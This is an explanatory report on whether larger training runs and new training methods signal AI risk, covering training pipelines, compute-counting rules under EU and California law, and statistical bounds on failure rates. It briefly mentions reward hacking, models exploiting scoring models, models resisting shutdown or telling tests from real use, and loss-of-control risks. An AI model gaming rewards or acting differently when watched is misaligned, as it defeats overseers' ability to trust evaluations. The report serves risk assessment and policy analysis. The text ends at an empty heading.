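# New training methods and larger training runs as warning signs of AI risk

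## How AI models are trained, and what can be new about one

A new AI model can differ from earlier ones in the amount and kind of training it received. Developers, outside testers and regulators often treat either difference as a warning sign, because a model produced by a much larger or unfamiliar training process may behave in ways that nobody has studied yet. This sign is easy to check, since a developer knows the planned size and design of a training run before it begins. But it is only indirect evidence of risk, because the size of a run does not determine whether the model is dangerous.

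This report is about general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. People in the field use "frontier models" to mean the most capable of these at any given time, but several laws define the term by the amount of computation used in training.

### From raw data to a working model

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, most of which set the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units. Programmers design the network's arrangement (its architecture), but training sets the values of the parameters. During training, the model processes an example and produces an output, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts,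 the patterns that a network comes to rely on emerge from this process and are not coded by hand. A developer with access to every parameter may therefore still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The developer gathers text, code, images and other data, filters out duplicates and some of the harmful material, and trains the model to predict what comes next. Text is split into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but does not yet work well as an assistant. Some models run only part of their network on each token. The parameters in that part are called active parameters, and their number determines how much arithmetic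 each token requires.

Post-training is all the training after that. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of the techniques, describes a shift from fairly simple training on instructions to systems with many stages. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. In distillation, those examples are the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which a "student" model learns to imitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly improve the best models, but it spreads their abilities to other models. Developers also train on synthetic data, which a program (often another model) generates for the purpose.

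In reinforcement learning, the model has no good answer to copy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe it as a loop. The model receives a prompt and produces answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the adjusted model goes round again. In symbols, the training tries to maximise the average, over prompts x and the model's answers y, of

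r(x, y)/c − D

Here r is the score, c is a constant, and D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model that entered the loop. The D term limits this movement. Without it, the model may lose its fluency or start reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that does not do what the task's designers wanted.

Much depends on where the score comes from. People can compare answers and reward the ones they prefer. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can check the result, and the score is often 1 or 0. Using a second model to score answers makes it possible to grade open-ended work and give partial credit for intermediate steps.

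Clay and colleagues tested how much partial credit matters, using deliberately tiny tasks such as producing a particular film quotation. With all-or-nothing scoring, a model that already gave the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it succeeded so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward. When near misses also earned credit, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the base model had practically never shown. The percentages will not carry over to industrial training runs, but the mechanism may well. All-or-nothing scoring mostly strengthens what a model could already do occasionally, while richer scoring can teach it new behaviour. If another model does the scoring, answers that exploit its errors are rewarded too.

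### What a FLOP is

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that AI chips mostly use. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to describe the speed of their products. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, instead compares it to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

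Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with one chip, Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The number 10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Each extra zero multiplies the number by ten, so 10^26 (also written 1e26) is ten times 10^25. A figure such as 0.5 × 10^25 is half of 10^25. At full speed, a thousand A100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations (FLOP), and ten thousand would perform 10^26 in the same time. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

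### New in scale, new in method

Novelty of scale is the degree to which a model's compute or data exceeds that of earlier models. In the simplest case, a developer keeps the architecture, kind of data and training steps of its last model and increases only the scale. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the *International AI Safety Report* attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger runs.

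Novelty of method is how much a model's training method differs from those used for earlier, better-studied models. Reasoning models are a clear example. Developers trained them to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer. A reasoning model can start from a base model no larger than the previous one and still approach a problem quite differently, working through several candidate answers where its predecessor would have given the first. This kind of novelty is temporary. Reasoning training was new in 2024 but is ordinary practice by late 2026.

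Real models usually combine new methods with larger training runs, but the distinction matters because a compute count measures only the size of the run. A model distilled from another may have used very little compute of its own and still do much of what the original does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. If so, methods account for a growing share of what is new about models.

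*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes frontier models as highly capable models that differ from others in scale, design, or their resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours. A developer can list the differences in scale and design before training a model, but has to test the model to discover its mix of capabilities.

### Tests, indicators and risk

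A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as hacking or biology. A tester might give the model some software and see whether it can find a weakness and write code to exploit it. Shevlane and colleagues pair these evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown.

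In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its internal scale. With suitable tools and access, the model can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

Even that is a finding about capability rather than risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as probability times severity over a period of time. The American aviation regulator, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI equivalent might be a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.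 Linking an indicator to a level of risk requires a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with an estimate at each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which task a model would have to master to increase a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points.

Training compute is an even more indirect indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for large-scale harm, and they recommend it only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The novelty of a training method is equally indirect, and it is also harder to measure because it has no unit.

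Some developers try to estimate the risk directly. OpenAI states in its May 2026 governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, from loss of control and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such estimates rest partly on capability evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evaluation results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

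### Who judges, and when

The developer is the first to judge a new model and knows the most about it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, depend on the access that a developer grants them. Regulators work largely from what the law requires companies to report. Sexton names the European Union, California and New York as places that regulate frontier developers, and all three use a compute count to help decide which models their rules cover. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary cooperation for its deeper checks. Outsiders find a new method harder to judge than a larger training run because, as the *International AI Safety Report*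 observes, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

The judgement comes up more than once in a model's life. Before training, developers have only a plan, but it already includes an estimate of the compute and a description of the method. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to test earlier models and small experimental ones at this stage, and to use the results to forecast what the full run will produce. A worrying forecast is a reason to change the method or train a smaller model.

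During training, the developer can test unfinished versions at intervals and pause if the results are alarming. Reinforcement learning has made testing during training more important. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

The developer's own staff use the model next, often long before the public does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why developers should decide separately whether to allow this use. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced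 a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use by staff.

Until recently, much outside testing of AI models happened only just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise while only staff are using a model. OpenAI is now trying an alternative in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part in the trial, a four-month project in which six people assess models throughout training, testing and internal use.

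### Two invented models

Neither of the models below exists. Suppose that a developer has an established model, A, and a successor, B, with these specifications:

| | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 150 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Post-training | 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, scored largely by another model |
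| Generating synthetic data | none | 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

B differs from A in scale, with more parameters and more training tokens. Its reinforcement learning is also new in scale, because the developer spent far more on it than on A's post-training, and possibly new in method, because a second model supplied most of the scores. B also learned partly from synthetic data, which was generated by a machine, and this raises another question of method. A regulator who received only a single compute total for each model would see none of these differences.

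Model A is B's predecessor, the earlier model whose test results might also apply to B. The developer will naturally rely on these results, but how far it can do so is less clear. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

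## Why a new model is treated as less well understood

Test results from an old model help to predict a new one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and nobody can yet tell from a model's design which ways those are. People who treat novelty as a warning sign reason roughly as follows:

1. Researchers learn how a model behaves mainly by testing and using it, because no theory predicts the behaviour from the design.
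2. What they learn about one model applies to another only as far as the two are alike.
3. The more a new model differs from those already studied, therefore, the weaker the evidence about it when training ends.
4. If a mistake could do severe harm, weak evidence is a reason to look more closely before relying on the model.

The last step is a judgement about caution, and most of the disagreement is about it.

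### Knowledge from testing and use

In some fields, such as physics, theory can stand in for experience. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Theory is much less useful for predicting what an AI model will do. Developers can forecast from the size of a training run how well a model will predict text on average, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls that average an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks. Researchers can also study which behaviour a training process incentivises. Shevlane and colleagues mention this approach but still treat testing as one of the main tools. As recently as April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues) found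 no stable scientific consensus in the field and described methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, especially because a model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the software around it.

Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do. They give the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Years later, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A model that nobody has used yet probably has more undiscovered behaviors than one people have used for years.

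Long before modern AI, safety engineers had to judge whether an old system's record applied to its replacement. When a manufacturer replaces a component, it often argues that the old one has a good record and that the new one is at least as good. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that such arguments, under names like "proven-in-use", are used in licensing many critical systems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues find in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that these arguments are attractive and well established for mechanical equipment but harder to apply to software. A small change to a program can introduce a fault that the old version never had. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which discusses systems such as flight controls and nuclear reactor protection,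 lists novelty alongside difficulty and complexity as things that "tend to militate against reliability".

Comparing a new version with the old one is even harder for AI models than for ordinary software. Training a model from scratch sets every parameter anew, so it leaves none of the unchanged parts that an inspector could rely on in a partly rewritten program.

The argument is about what people know about a model, which can change even when the model's parameters do not. People will understand B better after a year of heavy use than they did on its first day.

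### Two routes from novelty to risk

Larger training runs raise concern mainly because they may produce models with more dangerous abilities. Shevlane and colleagues observe that large-scale harm is hard to cause, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it, so a model that makes it easier could matter a great deal. Greater ability also removes the reassurance of low test scores, which developers were implicitly relying on, Lawrence Chan of METR told the news site Transformer in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. A model that does badly on a biology quiz seems unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon, but its score is no reassurance about a more capable successor. OpenAI has already lost this reassurance for hacking, where it rates Astra "Critical".

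Any large change, including one that adds no new ability, also widens the range of things the model might turn out to do. This uncertainty can raise the risk even if the average level of danger stays the same. In an invented example, an assessor scores danger from 0 to 10 and believes that A's score lies between 1 and 3 and B's between 0 and 4, with every value in each range equally likely. The expected score is 2 for both models. If severe harm becomes possible only above 3.5, B has a one-in-eight chance of exceeding that level and A has no chance.

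The result depends on the score at which severe harm becomes possible. If that score were 1, A would certainly be dangerous, and B would have a one-in-four chance of being safe. Wider uncertainty therefore raises the estimated risk from a successor to a safe model, but slightly lowers it for a successor to a dangerous one.

Separating the two routes helps the developer decide what to test. B's extra parameters and training tokens mostly create uncertainty about what it can do, which capability evaluations address. Its reinforcement learning, with scores supplied largely by another model, may also make it fail in different ways from earlier models. The developer chose many of its tests after seeing how those models failed, so the tests may miss new kinds of failure.

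### How the idea entered AI policy

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a way to train a model using feedback from an AI in place of much of the usual human feedback. The paper also gave an early warning that needing fewer people makes it easier to release systems that humans have not thoroughly tested and observed. Developers might then deploy models "with unforeseen failure modes". The researchers did not extend this warning to new training methods in general.

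Shevlane and colleagues appear to have made the earliest clear general statement that new models are less well understood, in a paper Google DeepMind announced on 25 May 2023. They give two reasons why frontier models are unusually risky. More capable models have more ways to cause harm, and "novel models are less well-understood by the research community". Their examples of a difference in design include new "alignment techniques", meaning methods for making a model behave as intended, so even a training method meant to improve safety counts as novel. However, they do not treat novelty alone as enough, since a weak model with a strange design would fall outside their definition of the frontier. They offer no measurements to support the second claim.

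In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered how a regulator might use the idea. Seven of the paper's 24 authors had also worked on the earlier one, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view. Under one of their options, the law would exempt any model expected to perform worse than the most capable models that have been shown to lack dangerous abilities, and cover the rest.

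An older model may have used more compute and data, while a newer one has a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset. Nobody can be sure in advance which of these differences will matter. Being different may therefore be enough to make the new model risky, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from dangerous ones. That would require information that is often commercially sensitive and hard to interpret.

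This reasoning appears in an appendix, and the paper draws no rule about training methods from it. The closest it comes to a rule is saying that developers should avoid large jumps in capability. A standard could define such a jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Some of the authors would prefer to define frontier development by its aim of producing novel and broad abilities, but their suggested test is also whether a model uses more training compute than those already deployed.

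The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, shows that the idea had little influence on official thinking about thresholds by June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of property that could bring a developer under a rule: the size of the company, the cost of the model (including its compute), the model's test results and its impact on society. They do not include the training method. They also ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. By that standard, a model trained in an unfamiliar way deserves little attention if it adds no new danger.

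### How novelty shrinks the evidence

Statistics offers a way to see how much a good record is worth. Suppose that assessors have watched n comparable cases and seen no failures. If every case has the same chance p of failing, and the cases are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

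If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Doctors use a simpler version, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

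Suppose developers have released 60 earlier general-purpose models, and none had a serious failure of some defined kind in its first year of use. (This record is invented, like models A and B.) A's training used only steps common to all 60, so an assessor might count them all as comparable. B's training included reinforcement learning scored largely by another model. Only ten of the 60 were trained that way, and only three of those had nearly as much of it as B.

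| Comparable earlier models (invented) | n | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 60, for model A | 60 | 4.9% |
| Those with scores largely from another model, for model B | 10 | 25.9% |
| Those that also had nearly as much reinforcement learning as B | 3 | 63.2% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

B's bound is higher than A's because fewer past cases are relevant to it. With no relevant cases, the record cannot rule out any failure rate. The table does not indicate that B is more likely to fail than A, and their true failure rates may be identical.

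The bound depends mostly on which cases the assessor treats as comparable. The other 50 models are arguably still some guide to B. If the assessor counts each of them as a fifth of a case, n rises to 20 and the bound falls to 14%. There is no agreed way to set that fraction for AI models, so two careful assessors could reach very different figures from the same record.

Independence is just as doubtful. Developers copy one another's methods, and models from one company share data, tools and staff. If the 60 models came from only five companies, and each company's models tended to succeed or fail together, the record would count as about five independent cases, and even A's bound would be 45%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to include doubt about independence in such a calculation, but the assessor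 must have some idea of how closely the cases are linked.

### Testing the new model directly

Novelty fades as a warning sign once testing begins, because the developer can test B itself thousands of times and the history of other models matters less. But by the same formula, if B passes 900 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.33% per use. Over 90,000 uses, that would still allow about 300 failures.

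Researchers can improve on this by extrapolating from how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a method used 900 samples to estimate the risk over 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, the forecasts could be sensitive to the choice of test questions. Anthropic calls the method imperfect but notes that standard evaluations cannot feasibly cover all of the rarest risks.

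A new training method could cause failures that the test questions don't cover. Direct tests measure how often a model fails only on the kinds of task that someone thought to include. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what models achieve on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, even a very large number of tests with checkable answers is weak evidence about how a model performs on open-ended tasks. Such tests are also weak evidence about any failure that B might show only over weeks of unsupervised work.

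### Objections to novelty as a sign of danger

A new method may be safer than the one it replaces. The method in *Constitutional AI* was designed to make models less harmful. Anderljung and colleagues want developers of frontier models to adopt the latest alignment techniques, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that a difference alone may make a model risky. Kapoor and colleagues say self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and they cite public resistance to these cars as a case where attachment to the familiar hinders progress.

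Defenders of the argument can accept that a new method may be safer on average, because it can still be less well understood, and developers can still use it under closer scrutiny. But scrutiny takes time and money. If every improvement in safety training brings extra checks while an outdated method passes without any, developers have a reason to keep the outdated method. A rule based on novelty therefore needs some way to give credit for changes that fix a known fault.

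Familiar systems can also be dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was an ordinary prediction tool, far from the frontier of AI, and it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. But they accept much of the argument's premise, because they think complex and less intelligible models are hard to validate for every condition they will encounter.

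*AI Systems of Concern* (2023) instead treats high capability as intrinsically dangerous when combined with certain traits, such as agent-like behaviour and long-range planning. It also counts a lack of human supervision or guardrails as a cause for concern. On this view, a capable model with those traits deserves close attention even if its developer has trained ten others the same way. This approach is more direct, but assessors can apply it fully only once there is a model to test, whereas they can spot a new method in the training plan. Novelty is therefore more useful as a reason to begin checking than as a reason to stop development, and a model whose abilities call for tests should get them even if its training method is familiar.

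The hardest objection is that uncertainty alone is not enough to decide whether to act early or wait. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" for this. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, while those that wait may be unprepared for a sudden leap in ability.

The upper bound alone is not enough to judge B's risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire when they feed into further decisions. They recommend instead a "candid" best estimate that starts from everything already known about the case. For B's ten clean cases, the bound is 26%. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would arrive at an average estimate of 8%. Another standard starting point, which gives more weight to rates near zero and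 near 100%, produces about 5%. The gap between those two estimates is a reason to use real knowledge about B where there is any. It would also be a mistake to compare A's bound with B's as if they were the two risks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* shows that comparisons based on the rule of three can produce incoherent assessments.

Which way to err depends on how much harm each error would do and whether anyone can undo it. A delay of a few weeks to test B is usually recoverable, although it is a real loss for the people B would have helped. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot take them back. Anderljung and colleagues account for this difference by proposing a separate category for models in which assessors have found no severe risk but about which they remain notably uncertain. The developer would keep such a model's parameters away from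 high-risk parties and monitor the model with particular care. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared within a period such as 12 months, the restrictions could end.

Kapoor and colleagues would put less weight on judging each model correctly in advance. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, people would often discover a mistake about B before its effects had spread far. This argument is more convincing for uses that depend on institutions, such as a hospital changing how it treats patients, than for deliberate misuse, because a criminal group that wants B's help with hacking does not have to wait for anyone else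 to adopt it.

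## Counting the compute in a training run

Developers count the operations in a training run either from the model's design or from the use of their chips. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts both approaches and gives a formula for each. Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder than applying the formulas.

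### Counting from the model's design

For a language model, training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. Two come from the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. In this pass, the network multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass, which traces the error back through the network, takes about four more, with two to work out how to adjust the parameter and two to pass the error to the layer before.

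*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula for most cases. The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, because attention adds little unless the texts are very long. The Commission's version uses total parameters because it covers only dense models, which run their whole network on every token. For a model that runs only part of its network on each token, using total parameters would overstate the compute, sometimes several times over.

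### Counting from the chips

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists 989 trillion operations per second for its H100 chip with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so an assessor who uses the wrong peak speed will misestimate the compute by a factor of two.

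### Checking the methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to try both. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware count, Meta reports 30.84 million H100 hours. At full speed, the GPUs would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta put utilisation in the main phase of pretraining at about 40%, which reduces the total to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the design formula gives.

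Attention explains about half the gap. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25. NVIDIA's benchmark figure for the model, 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, is also 9% more per token than the simple formula gives. The rest of the gap implies that utilisation averaged about 37% over all the hours. The main reason for this utilisation is more likely to be less efficient phases, such as training on long texts, than chip failures. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

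Small errors in the inputs matter more than this gap. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which would put Llama's total at 5.5 × 10^25. Meta also reports 39.3 million hours for three models combined, and an assessor who used that figure would get 5.6 × 10^25 even at 40% utilisation. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most, even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

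### What belongs in the total

The EU's AI Act counts computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission takes this to mean all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a single sentence on what to count, which "shall include" the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

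| | European Commission guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Base model under a fine-tune | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | Compute for all the combined parts included | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Left out | Not mentioned |
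| Training a model that scores answers | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Accuracy | Within 30% | Not mentioned |

California's law lists what a compute count must include but not what it may omit, so an item the law doesn't mention could still count. Two careful developers could therefore report different totals for the same model.

**Reinforcement learning.** Six operations per parameter is too few here, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter. If another model of the same size scores the answer, that takes two more. Learning from the token takes the usual six, for a total of ten. A developer who applied the simple formula to these tokens would report only 60% of the compute, and even less if the developer discarded many of the model's answers.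 The Commission exempts the compute for training the scoring model, but its list of exemptions does not cover running it.

Until recently, such omissions hardly mattered. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of preference tuning for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model.

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission expects the compute count to cover all 100. It exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, since such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer could therefore lower a model's count by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave out all synthetic data, because developers can reuse it for other models, as they can with text written by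 people, and because auditors would struggle to identify it. They concede that the AI Act names it explicitly.

The Commission doesn't count failed experiments, because they improve the final model only through what people learned from them. It also excludes recomputation, in which chips repeat part of a calculation to avoid storing the result. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects to both exclusions because developers could use them to hide large parts of their work from regulators. The better rule depends on the purpose of the count. Including failed runs helps show how much a company is able to train, but it adds little to an estimate of how far the finished model differs from earlier ones, because those runs leave nothing in the model's parameters.

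**Merged models and fine-tunes.** If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule counts the result as 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, though they acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. If the merged models share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once.

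A fine-tuned model inherits the count of its base under both sets of rules. Someone who spends 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B still ends up with a model of about 3.8 × 10^25. (A separate EU test, based on a third of the original compute, decides whether the person who modified it takes on a developer's duties.)

The European rules on counting compute appear unchanged since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists amendments to the AI Act, but none on this subject. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model meets the definition.

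### The count for models A and B

For the two invented models, the design formula gives the compute for pretraining, and the other figures come from their specifications.

| FLOP | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 150 billion × 20 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 | 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion = 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Post-training | 0.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| **Total without synthetic data** | **2.0 × 10^25** | **5.0 × 10^25** |
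| Generating synthetic data | none | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| **Total with synthetic data** | **2.0 × 10^25** | **5.5 × 10^25** |

If B's synthetic data are private, its developer should report 5.5 × 10^25 to the Commission. Under the wording of California's law, the figure is 5.0 × 10^25, although a regulator might argue for the higher one.

The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and expects the developer to document its assumptions and uncertainties. This margin gives a range of about 3.9 to 7.2 × 10^25 for B and 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25 for A, so B used more compute than A even with the largest permitted errors.

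Reinforcement learning makes a hardware count for B less reliable. Suppose B's developer used H100 chips with 16-bit numbers and achieved 40% utilisation in pretraining. Reinforcement learning might reach only 20%, because a model writes its answers one token at a time and the chips spend longer waiting. Pretraining would then take about 21 million chip-hours and reinforcement learning about 28 million, even though reinforcement learning involves fewer operations. An assessor who applied 40% to all 49 million hours would calculate 7.0 × 10^25 operations for the two stages, when the correct total is 5.0 × 10^25. Calculating each stage separately avoids the error, but only the developer is likely to know the utilisation at each stage.

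### What an accurate count misses

The research organisation Epoch AI argues, in an analysis written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining consistently produced stronger models. Adding together the compute from all stages made sense because pretraining dominated the total. In B's case, reinforcement learning accounts for 40% of the total before synthetic data is counted, and an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pretraining.

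Epoch AI's main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. However, OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also spent longer on each question. The gains therefore reflect extra compute during use as well as more efficient training.

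In distillation, a student model benefits from its teacher's training, but the Commission leaves that training out of the student's total. Suppose that B's developer uses B to teach a small model with 20 billion active parameters over 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 0.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and running B over the same tokens to produce the outputs that the student imitates takes 0.2 × 10^25. Even if the developer reports both, the student's total is about a twentieth of B's.

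Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators assume distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model by up to about a factor of ten. This figure is generous because it rests partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which doesn't measure the compute saved at equal performance. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also describe how a developer could train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only the student, whose compute count is low.

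Other omissions are harder to quantify. Epoch AI mentions training scoring models and using models to build whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Kimi K2's developers, in China, built environments this way. For phi-4, a model trained on an unusually large share of synthetic data, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. That compute would count under the Commission's rules if the data were private, but it might not under California's wording.

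### Compute at the time of use

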